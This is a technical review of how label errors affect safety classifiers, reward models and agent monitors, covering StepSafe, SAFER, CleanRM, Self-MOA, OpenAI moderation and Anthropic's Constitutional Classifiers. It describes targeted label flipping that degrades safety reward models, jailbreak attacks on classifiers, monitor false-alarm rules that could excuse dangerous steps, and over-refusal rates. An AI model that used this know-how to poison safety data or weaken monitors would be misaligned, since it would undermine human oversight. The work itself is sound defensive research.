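Disagreement between two reward models can also reveal errors, without a safety judge. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains an attacker to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Adv-RM deals with general answer quality, not safety. It keeps an answer if the first model scores it above the average for ordinary answers and the two models disagree unusually strongly. It then trains the first model to rank that answer below an ordinary one.

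Redwood had tried rewarding disagreement between two classifiers, but this often found harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly flagged. Adv-RM specifies which model should give the high score, so it searches only for overrated answers. For three widely used reward models, people agreed in 100%, 83% and 79% of comparisons that the attacker's answer was worse. The remaining pairs would enter training with the wrong label. Another model would not have been a reliable substitute for the human judges, since a Llama judge agreed in only 24% of cases for the reward model where people agreed in 83%.

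About 1,000 of these pairs gave the best results, and adding more made the trained model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer fool the reward model. In tests with real preference data, language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that both reward models overrate.

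ARES repairs its reward model once, before training the target model. *TriPlay-RL* instead retrains its evaluator in every cycle, on answers labelled by a majority vote of several other models. Any error that most of those models share can therefore re-enter the evaluator each cycle.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a classifier that monitors an AI agent and decides before each action whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. The researchers collect the violations that the classifier missed and the safe steps that it flagged, and have language models write new scenarios of the same types. Each of the 512 unsafe scenarios is paired with a harmless one that is identical up to the decisive step and then differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. For example, an agent might switch off a laptop's security program with the owner's permission in one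 version and without it in the other. Of the pairs, 328 address the classifier's errors and 184 address gaps in the existing data.

The monitor also learns from rules about its own false alarms. When the same type of false alarm recurs, it writes a rule explaining why such a step is safe. The system keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of a small sample of those false alarms and none of up to five similar violations. During training, a copy of the monitor given these rules guides the version without them.

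Gu and colleagues first tried explaining only the violations, which reduced the share of safe tasks that the monitor did not flag from 79.1% to 77.1%. Adding the false-alarm rules raised it to 80.0%, but also slightly increased the share of violations that the monitor missed or caught too late, from 20.4% to 21.3%. As with FalseReject, examples of what not to flag offset the effect of training on harm, but StepSafe derives them from the monitor's mistakes.

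Language models, mainly GPT-5.6, supplied and checked the labels that determine what counts as a mistake. If they label a dangerous step as safe, the log records the monitor's correct alarm as a false alarm. The monitor may then write a rule that excuses that kind of step, and the system will accept the rule unless it also excuses one of the known violations used to test it.

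## Preference data filtered by a classifier or mislabelled on purpose

Methods like ARES and StepSafe remove only some label errors from the training set. The damage from the rest depends on how many there are and which examples they affect. Researchers have studied this by removing suspect labels from safety data or adding wrong ones. Of the five experiments described here, only one, on small language models, generates attacks on the model it trains. The other four train on fixed collections of safety data, though three test the finished models on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training).

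### Random errors and errors tied to content

Suppose a classifier labels every item in a training set and its errors are random, so that its true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ are the same whatever the text says. If $h(x)$ is the probability that an item with text $x$ is truly harmful, the probability that it gets the label "harmful" is

$$f + (t-f)\,h(x)$$

A model trained on these labels learns this quantity instead of $h(x)$. If $t$ is greater than $f$, the quantity increases with $h(x)$, so the model still ranks items in the right order. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) states the same condition as a requirement that the two flip rates, the share of harmful items labelled harmless and the share of harmless items labelled harmful, add up to less than 1.

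Random labelling errors move the cutoff between harmful and harmless. If $t$ is the share of harmful items labelled "harmful" and $f$ is the share of harmless items given that label, an item that is 50% likely to be harmful gets the label with probability $(t+f)/2$. This matches the cutoff used in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019). With $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, the right cutoff is 47.5%, so keeping the usual 50% makes little difference. The MLCommons judges wrongly flagged far more safe answers, and the right cutoff for their labels is 61%. A model trained on those labels with a cutoff of 50% would treat an item as harmful once its true probability of harm passed about 26%.

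This result assumes a flexible model and plenty of data. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that random errors can leave simple linear models, trained with common loss functions, hardly better than guessing. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) cites a similar weakness in several widely used losses and proposes weighting the examples so that developers can still use any ordinary loss. If developers know the two flip rates, they can also change the loss. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that training on noisy labels with the changed loss has the same best solution as training on clean ones.

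Errors tied to content are worse because a model can learn them. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates a model's error on noisy labels to its error on clean ones. With two classes, and label errors that are equally likely in both, the relation works out to

$$\text{measured error} = \eta + (1-2\eta)R + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(x), \eta(x)\big)$$

where $R$ is the model's true error rate, $\eta(x)$ is the chance that the label on $x$ is wrong, $\eta$ is the average of that chance, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the model is right about $x$ and 0 if it isn't. When errors are random, the covariance is zero. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the model with the lowest measured error is then also the most accurate one.

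Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and 10% of the questions contain a violent figure of speech. One model is right about every question, and another is wrong only about the questions with violent figures of speech. If the label errors are random, the perfect model disagrees with 10% of the labels and the flawed one with 18%, so training favours the perfect model. If all the label errors fall on the questions with violent figures of speech, the perfect model still disagrees with 10% of the labels but the flawed one disagrees with none. Training then favours the flawed model, and collecting more data with the same classifier doesn't help.

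Adversarial training makes such errors likely, because an attacker rewarded by a classifier keeps returning to texts that the classifier misclassifies. If developers also train only on flagged items, every item in the set has the same label. Within that set, $t$ and $f$ are both 100%, whatever they were in the pool, so the labels don't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones and no correction based on flip rates can work. Without human labels, Redwood's attacks would also have shared a single label, because the classifier had flagged none of them. The theory of random errors therefore applies to training sets with both flagged and unflagged items, but adversarial training often uses only one kind.

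### Filtering two public datasets

Much safety tuning uses preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the one Meta used for its reward model, with the score replaced by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

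Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a reference copy of the model, usually saved before training, gives to the same answer, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, even if the chosen answer is harmful.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as safe or unsafe in 92,840 preference pairs from two widely used public collections. They kept only the 10,931 pairs (11.8%) with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

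The two collections failed for different reasons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer of two answers, and the judge found 82.2% of those answers unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, "rejected" often marks the less helpful answer, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen answer offers to help, and the rejected one declines to give the address.

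By Kumar and colleagues' counts, only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs were inverted, meaning that the chosen answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe, although they describe the labels as "effectively inverted". The chosen answer was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs and the rejected answer was safe in 2.1%. These sum to 84.3%, but 84.0% of pairs failed the filter, so about 0.3% met both conditions. The same calculation for HH-RLHF gives the rest of the table.

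| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 1,000 of the 92,840 pairs had reversed labels. Most of the others were valid comparisons but poorly suited to teaching a model to refuse. A pair of harmful answers teaches the model to prefer the milder one, without a safe alternative to learn from. A pair of safe answers teaches it about helpfulness or style. Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2 were a similar mix.

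The researchers removed the built-in refusals from Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, these models gave harmful answers about 85% of the time on average. Training them on the filtered pairs with ordinary DPO reduced that to 23.5%, and wrong refusals on XSTest stayed below 2%. A curriculum that trained on the easy pairs before the hard ones, and updated the reference copy between stages, reduced the harmful share further, to 9.9%. It also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks to 20.9%, from 37.4% with ordinary DPO.

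These results don't isolate the effect of filtering, because every version was trained on filtered pairs. The drop from 23.5% to 9.9% measures the effect of the curriculum, and the drop from 85% measures the effect of safety training as a whole. A direct test would train the same model in the same way on 10,931 pairs drawn at random from the unfiltered data.

The closest comparison is a second experiment on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, in which people had labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. After ordinary DPO on this larger set, the Llama model gave harmful answers 72.2% of the time and the Qwen model 58.5%, compared with 22% and 38% after training on the filtered pairs. The trained models ranked only about 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs correctly, against nearly 90% for the filtered data, which suggests that the BeaverTails labels were noisier. But the two sets also differ in their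 prompts. BeaverTails supplied about ten pairs for each of only 4,617 prompts, so label quality may not explain the whole gap.

The filter, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers from the tested models, 100 that it had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe. They disagreed with 13 of the "safe" verdicts and one of the "unsafe" ones. If the same share of "safe" verdicts were wrong in the training data, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen answers would be harmful, and DPO would teach the model to prefer them. The share could be higher in PKU-SafeRLHF, where harmful answers are common. GPT-4o-mini also scored the finished models, so the test could miss the same harm as the filter.

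The curriculum could make such errors affect training earlier. It treats a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. These untrained models mostly comply with harmful requests, so a pair with a harmful chosen answer and a safe rejected one would usually look easy and enter training at the start.

### Flipping a few hundred labels

Another way to measure the harm from wrong labels is to add them deliberately. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of a training set, then trained small reward models on it, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The set had about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, another publicly available safety dataset.

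Shi and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of targeted flips. The first kind flipped the pairs with the largest gap between the reward model's two scores. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They then flipped the pairs in which these features most clearly favoured the chosen answer.

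The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench. With no flips, it was 92.3%.

| Pairs flipped | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Largest score gap | 89.9% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Strongest safety features | 83.1% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 71.8% |

Flipping about 500 carefully chosen pairs lowered the model's score by nine points, while flipping about 5,000 random pairs had no measurable effect on it. The larger model showed the same pattern. This agrees with the theory, since random flips mostly preserve the ranking and targeted flips train the model on a consistent wrong rule. However, randomly flipping 5% of the pairs did lower the smaller model's accuracy on ordinary chat, from 89.4% to 84.1%.

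The targeted flips mislabel the clearest examples of safe behaviour, which a safety classifier would seldom get wrong. A real classifier's errors aren't random either, but they are concentrated in borderline text, so the experiment is close to a worst case. In adversarial training too, the overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong and all of them concern one kind of request, an audit of a few hundred random examples could easily find one error or none.

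Removing pairs had much smaller effects. When the researchers deleted the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest on the safety features, accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% on the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% on the larger one. Removing more pairs helped less, and the researchers suggest that heavier filtering also discards rare borderline cases that the model needs. Randomly removing up to 10% of pairs changed accuracy by about one point at most. The gains from filtering are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For the larger model with 8% removed, one table gives 95.95% and another gives 94.83%, which is slightly below the score with no removal.

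Shi and colleagues measured only the reward models, so their results don't show how much these models would harm a language model trained with them. The effect could be weaker in the language model if the responses the reward models misrank seldom came up during training, or stronger if the language model learned to produce whatever the reward models overrated.

### Training a language model on a corrupted reward

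Two papers from the same group examine how wrong labels affect the language model that is eventually trained. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the severity ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF to two classes and flipped 20% of the labels in each class. They trained one reward model on these labels normally and another with their own method, SelectiveRM.

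SelectiveRM matches each labelled answer with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. It leaves the labels that disagree most with those predictions unmatched, so they drop out of training. With 20% of the labels flipped, it would ideally discard about 20% of the data.

On test data with correct labels, ordinary training reached an $R^2$ of 0.642 and SelectiveRM reached 0.772. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers flipped only 5% of the labels, SelectiveRM reached 0.791, so the fourfold increase in random errors lowered its $R^2$ by only 0.019.

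SelectiveRM's weakness is that it relies on most similar examples being labelled correctly. It can detect a classifier's mistakes on a few scattered questions about closing programs because the labels on similar questions contradict them. But if the classifier mislabels nearly all such questions, the wrong labels agree with one another, and SelectiveRM may discard the few correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial settings could break their assumption in this way.

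In their second paper, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, made the flips depend on content. They trained a reward model on clean labels and used its scores to decide how likely each label was to flip. CleanRM then estimates a separate $t$ and $f$ for each answer, with the help of a small set of correct labels (5% of the training data). It uses these rates to correct the loss. If $\ell_1$ is the ordinary loss for the label "harmful" and $\ell_0$ the loss for "harmless", the corrected versions are

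$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell_1 - (1-t)\,\ell_0}{t-f} \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{t\,\ell_0 - f\,\ell_1}{t-f}$$

Averaged over the possible label errors, these losses equal the loss on the true label. With $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, the correction is slight, and an answer labelled harmless has a loss of $1.06\,\ell_0 - 0.06\,\ell_1$. If the classifier wrongly flags 60% of harmless answers on some topic and $t$ stays at 90%, the loss becomes $3\,\ell_0 - 2\,\ell_1$. The "harmless" labels, which are rarer on that topic, then count for much more, to make up for the harmless answers that were wrongly flagged.

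One comparison in the paper directly tests whether content matters. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training reached an $R^2$ of 0.652. Correcting the loss function with a single flip rate for all answers raised it only to 0.689, but estimating the rates for each answer raised it to 0.803. On HelpSteer, which is rated for helpfulness, the three figures, in the same order, were −0.187, 0.100 and 0.343, so ordinary training did worse there than always guessing the average. A developer who measures one average $t$ and $f$ and corrects for them can therefore expect to recover only part of the lost accuracy.

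Both papers then used the reward models to train language models with 20 steps of reinforcement learning on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated safe on three sets of jailbreak prompts, first after training with the ordinary reward model and then after training with the corrected one.

| Language model and correction | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
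| Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM | 72.7% → 74.5% | 21.7% → 26.8% | 65.8% → 68.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, SelectiveRM | 95.3% → 96.5% | 78.4% → 82.0% | 78.2% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 66.5% → 79.4% | 28.7% → 51.5% | 59.5% → 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM | 52.2% → 69.6% | 39.9% → 58.2% | 46.3% → 57.5% |

Correcting for random flips raised safety by one to five points, compared with 11 to 23 points for content-tied flips. The larger gains would be expected if content-tied errors do more damage, but the two experiments used different language models and judges, and CleanRM also had correct labels to learn from. When Pan and colleagues applied SelectiveRM to the content-tied flips, it closed roughly half to four-fifths of the gap between ordinary training and CleanRM on five of the six tests, and about two-fifths on the other.

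Neither paper used a reward model trained only on correct labels to train a language model. The table therefore shows how much each correction helped, but not how much the wrong labels reduced safety in total. Both papers also tested the language models only on harmful prompts, so the results don't measure over-refusal.

Both papers use jailbreaks only in the final test. To apply CleanRM in adversarial training, developers would need correct labels for the current round's attacks, because the error rates change as the target and attacker change. The correction also fails where the classifier flags every answer on a topic, because $t$ and $f$ are then equal and the denominator is zero. Only people or a better classifier can supply the missing information in that case.

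### Selecting attacks by safety and helpfulness

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained on attacks. Their system, Self-MOA, builds on the APRT attacker of Jiang and colleagues and applies it to four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers.

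In each of 15 rounds, one attacker model expands 1,000 harmful requests and another disguises their intent. The target gives several answers to each disguised request. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and a second model scores them for helpfulness. A request counts as a successful attack if at least one answer has a safety score below 0.58 and a helpfulness score above 0.2. The researchers took both thresholds from Jiang and colleagues and didn't vary them, unlike Ge and colleagues in MART.

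The target learns from preference pairs. The system ranks the answers to a request by helpfulness and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It keeps a pair if the more helpful answer leads by more than 0.1 on either score. The more helpful answer is then labelled "chosen", as it often is in HH-RLHF, but on an attack prompt it may well be the harmful one. To counter this, the training loss also includes the two safety scores, with a weight of 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness.

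This design depends heavily on Llama Guard. If it gives a harmful answer the same high safety score as a refusal, the scores cancel out, leaving only the preference for the more helpful answer, so training favours the harmful one. If a rewritten request is no longer harmful but Llama Guard wrongly flags an answer to it, training pushes the target towards over-refusal.

On six sets of harmful prompts, an automatic evaluator rated models trained with Self-MOA 41.2% safer and 9.4% less helpful than the same models with their safety training removed. Saha and colleagues also compared Self-MOA with training on about 70,000 human-labelled PKU pairs. Self-MOA used between a sixth and an eleventh as much data, but its models were 17.1% safer on the same prompts. Both methods made the models between 4% and 5% less helpful on harmless prompts.

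Human raters also judged Self-MOA safer than the PKU-trained models, but put its advantage at 7.9%. They used a different scale, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The models' training also differed in several ways, including the prompts, the source of the labels and the amount of data. If the PKU pairs resembled those that Kumar and colleagues filtered, most of the chosen answers in the PKU data would have been harmful, which could explain part of the gap.

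Saha and colleagues didn't add, remove or correct any labels, so their results show that an automatic system can improve safety despite its errors, but not how much those errors reduce the improvement. To measure this, they could have people relabel one round's answers and train two copies of the target on the same prompts, one with Llama Guard's scores and one with the human labels. Each round has 1,000 requests with several answers each. If no request drew more than six answers, people would label at most 6,000, fewer than the 6,642 that people read for *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

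## Moderation classifiers trained on traffic in which harm is rare

Self-MOA's attacks all begin as harmful requests, so harm is common in its classifier's input. Ordinary users seldom write such requests, so developers who want to train a moderation classifier on real messages must first find the few harmful ones, and once the classifier is running, most of the messages it flags may be harmless.

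### Choosing live traffic for people to label

OpenAI's older moderation system, from 2022–23, still illustrates the problem of choosing training data from traffic in which harm is rare. The classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and for severe forms of the first three. People labelled the texts from live traffic, so the classifier's scores determined only which texts they read.

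In each round, Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal details and scored the texts with the latest classifier. They then chose texts for labelling in three ways. They picked some at random, which kept part of the data representative of real traffic. They picked others from texts that scored above a threshold in at least one category, and others with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This kind of selection is called active learning.

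To test this, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 texts from live traffic and added about 2,000 of them to the training set, chosen either by active learning or at random.

| Category | Share of random texts | Share of selected texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
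| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

At these rates, 2,000 random texts would include about two on self-harm and probably no more than one hateful threat. The same number of selected texts would include about 37 on self-harm and 13 hateful threats. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random sampling had in every category.

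Selection raised the overall share of undesired texts from 3.4% to 40%, multiplying the odds by about 19. The 2,000 selected texts contained only about 5% of the undesired texts in the pool of 500,000. Missing the other 95% would make a filter useless, but this selection was limited by how many texts people could label.

As in Redwood's project, people corrected the texts that the classifier wrongly flagged, so these errors did little damage and even supplied useful counterexamples. Harmful texts that the classifier missed were a harder problem, because only random sampling could pick a text that the classifier confidently scored as safe. If the classifier caught 90% of self-harm texts, people would have to read about 11,000 random texts to find one it had missed.

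### Finding wrong labels and over-weighted phrases

The human labels contained mistakes too. To find them, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training set in two, trained a model on each part and used it to score the other. They then audited some of the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every example with such a mismatch.

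Like SelectiveRM, this check catches scattered errors but not a consistent mistake, which both models would learn.

In a separate check, the researchers looked for phrases that the classifier weighted too heavily. They deleted words from training texts until the score dropped below 0.8, which cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe according to other classifiers and keyword lists. The rest showed that the classifier was sometimes reacting to punctuation or had memorised whole examples.

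The neutral phrase "all immigrants" was enough by itself for the classifier to mark a text as hateful. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were undesired, and the classifier had apparently learned that proportion.

Before each release, OpenAI staff also searched for weaknesses that the test set didn't cover. This red-teaming showed that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. It also gave high scores to sentences containing the word "black", even one about cats.

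The researchers addressed such weaknesses with synthetic examples. In one set, they used the same insult with different subjects, labeling it hateful when aimed at an ethnic group but safe when aimed at a blanket. They also had GPT-3 write the first self-harm examples because public datasets contained few.

The next table shows how much each source of data helped, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across thresholds. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the base rate, so the score isn't inflated when harm is rare.

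| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

Synthetic data helped with hate, where the templates targeted a known fault, but labelled traffic helped far more in all three categories. The test texts also came from live traffic, so the test favoured training data from the same source.

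Synthetic text without human labels made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated two synthetic examples for every labelled one, and gave each synthetic example the label its prompt implied. If GPT-3 wrote something harmless when prompted for something undesired, the example got the wrong label. They suspect that this noise degraded a model that already had good data.

### Generating both classes from a written list

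Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generated harmful and harmless examples instead of searching traffic for rare harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that block content about weapons of mass destruction, one checking the user's prompt and the other checking Claude's answer as it appears.

The training data comes from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless categories. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. The harmless categories include school chemistry and common medicines, but also harms outside the classifier's task, such as making a fake ID.

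A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then make more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and putting them into known attack formats. For some classifiers, they also have a model write new attacks. They add ordinary harmless requests and answers, collected from contractors instead of users.

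Because developers choose how many harmful and harmless examples to generate, they set the base rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an early version of the dataset had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. People would have had to read about 39 million randomly sampled messages from OpenAI's traffic to find 35,000 self-harm texts.

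The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one. Adding examples from it improved attack detection by more than 40%, even though the training set already included ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by adding categories that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked.

Generated labels can still be wrong. Model-written attacks improved the first classifiers, but the researchers left this data out of the chemical-weapons version because the data's supposedly benign examples were too close to the harmful categories. They recommend checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

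### Measuring false positives on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds using two other datasets: WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations.

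The first prototype refused about 44% of real Claude traffic, which made it far too strict to deploy. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking this version, and none reported getting even half-detailed answers to all ten target questions. An improved version refused 1.74% of real traffic. The chemical-weapons version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 random conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. The success rate for kinds of attacks held out from training fell from 86% to 4.4%.

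When $b$ is close to zero, the flagged share is almost equal to the false-positive rate $f$, so the researchers could estimate $f$ without labelling the conversations.

This average combines very different rates for different topics. The same classifiers flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26% of those from GPQA, a harder, graduate-level test. Of the chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered.

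Harm is much more common in a balanced training set than in deployment. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations ($t$), ignoring the effect of Claude's own refusals, and 0.38% of harmless ones ($f$). A flag then multiplies the odds of harm by 250. Precision would be 99.6% on a balanced set, but 2.4% in traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

A classifier's scores also mean something different when harm is rare. If the classifier is well calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a conversation is harmful are 99 to 1. In traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. Developers therefore need to set the threshold on traffic that resembles deployment, even if the classifier looked almost perfect in training.

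The harmless text in generated data also differs from that in user traffic, because many generated examples deliberately cover chemistry close to the boundary with harmful content, while most users ask about unrelated subjects. Those unrelated requests help keep the overall false-positive rate low, but they don't reduce false positives on chemists' requests.

### A cheap classifier in front of a better one

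Running a good classifier on every message is expensive, and the chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. A cascade reduces this cost by using a classifier that needs less compute to clear most traffic and pass only suspicious messages to a better one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which rejected most negatives in a first layer that needed little computation.

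Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied it to Claude. Their first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activity while Claude is writing. This costs almost nothing because Claude has already produced the activity. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores:

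$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Training the probe involved another kind of label error. Each label covers a whole exchange, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange also counts as harmful. If half of the exchanges that begin in the same way turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. The researchers reduced this effect by weighting the loss at each position $i$ by

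$$w_i = \frac{e^{\bar z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. Positions that look harmless have little weight, so the probe can score the opening as safe without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, the largest weights fall on the probe's worst false alarms.

In December 2025, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what it received.

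The effect on precision depends on how much of the traffic was harmful, which the paper doesn't report. The table assumes that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, that the probe catches 95% of harmful exchanges, and that the second stage keeps 90 of every 95 caught. The totals in the first row follow from the reported rates.

| | All traffic | Escalated by the probe | Flagged in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
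| Exchanges | 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 500 |
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Harmful share | 0.01% | 0.17% | 18% |

A flag from the probe multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by about 17, and a flag from the second stage multiplies them by about 127. The second number has to be measured on escalated exchanges, because a classifier's error rates on ordinary traffic can be misleading there, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed for judges. On attacks collected from human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with the second classifier's scores than another fine-tuned classifier's did, which suggests that the two stages make fairly different mistakes.

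A cascade can be slightly more accurate than its best classifier alone when its classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found this on a fixed test set in their earlier study of costs. They attributed it to the first stage clearing many more of the second stage's would-be false positives than its true positives. They warn that the advantage may not hold against people who attack the first stage, because the second stage never sees what the first has cleared.

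A two-stage classifier uses an average of $C_1 + q_1 C_2$ compute per input, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the compute each stage uses and $q_1$ is the share of inputs the first stage escalates to the second. In an intermediate version, the first stage used one-third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of inputs. That version therefore used about 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute lowered the ratio to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

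| System | Relative cost | Live traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. However, their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third, and two of the other systems refused less. The improvement in robustness from adding the probe is also uncertain. The final system had one serious failure in about 198,000 queries. At the previous system's rate, we would expect 1.7 such failures in that many queries, and would see one or none almost half the time.

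### How much live traffic is harmful

How rare harmful traffic is depends on the definition of harm. In OpenAI's random samples, 3.4% of texts were undesired, but nearly half of those involved sexual content. Requests for help with weapons are much rarer, and Cunningham and colleagues treated the harmful share of production traffic as negligible when they calculated costs.

As with MART's reward model, precision is at most $b/q$, the harmful share divided by the flagged share. With the 0.05% flagged in December 2025, precision could be at most 20% if one exchange in 10,000 was harmful, and 2% if one in 100,000 was. For half of the flags to be correct, at least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be harmful.

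According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check the human messages in about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful contained potentially dual-use information, which could serve good or bad ends.

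The scan therefore had a precision of about zero as a search for real misuse. Many of its flags may still have correctly identified dangerous text, since red-teamers write dangerous requests on purpose. The scan also can't measure how much harm the model missed.

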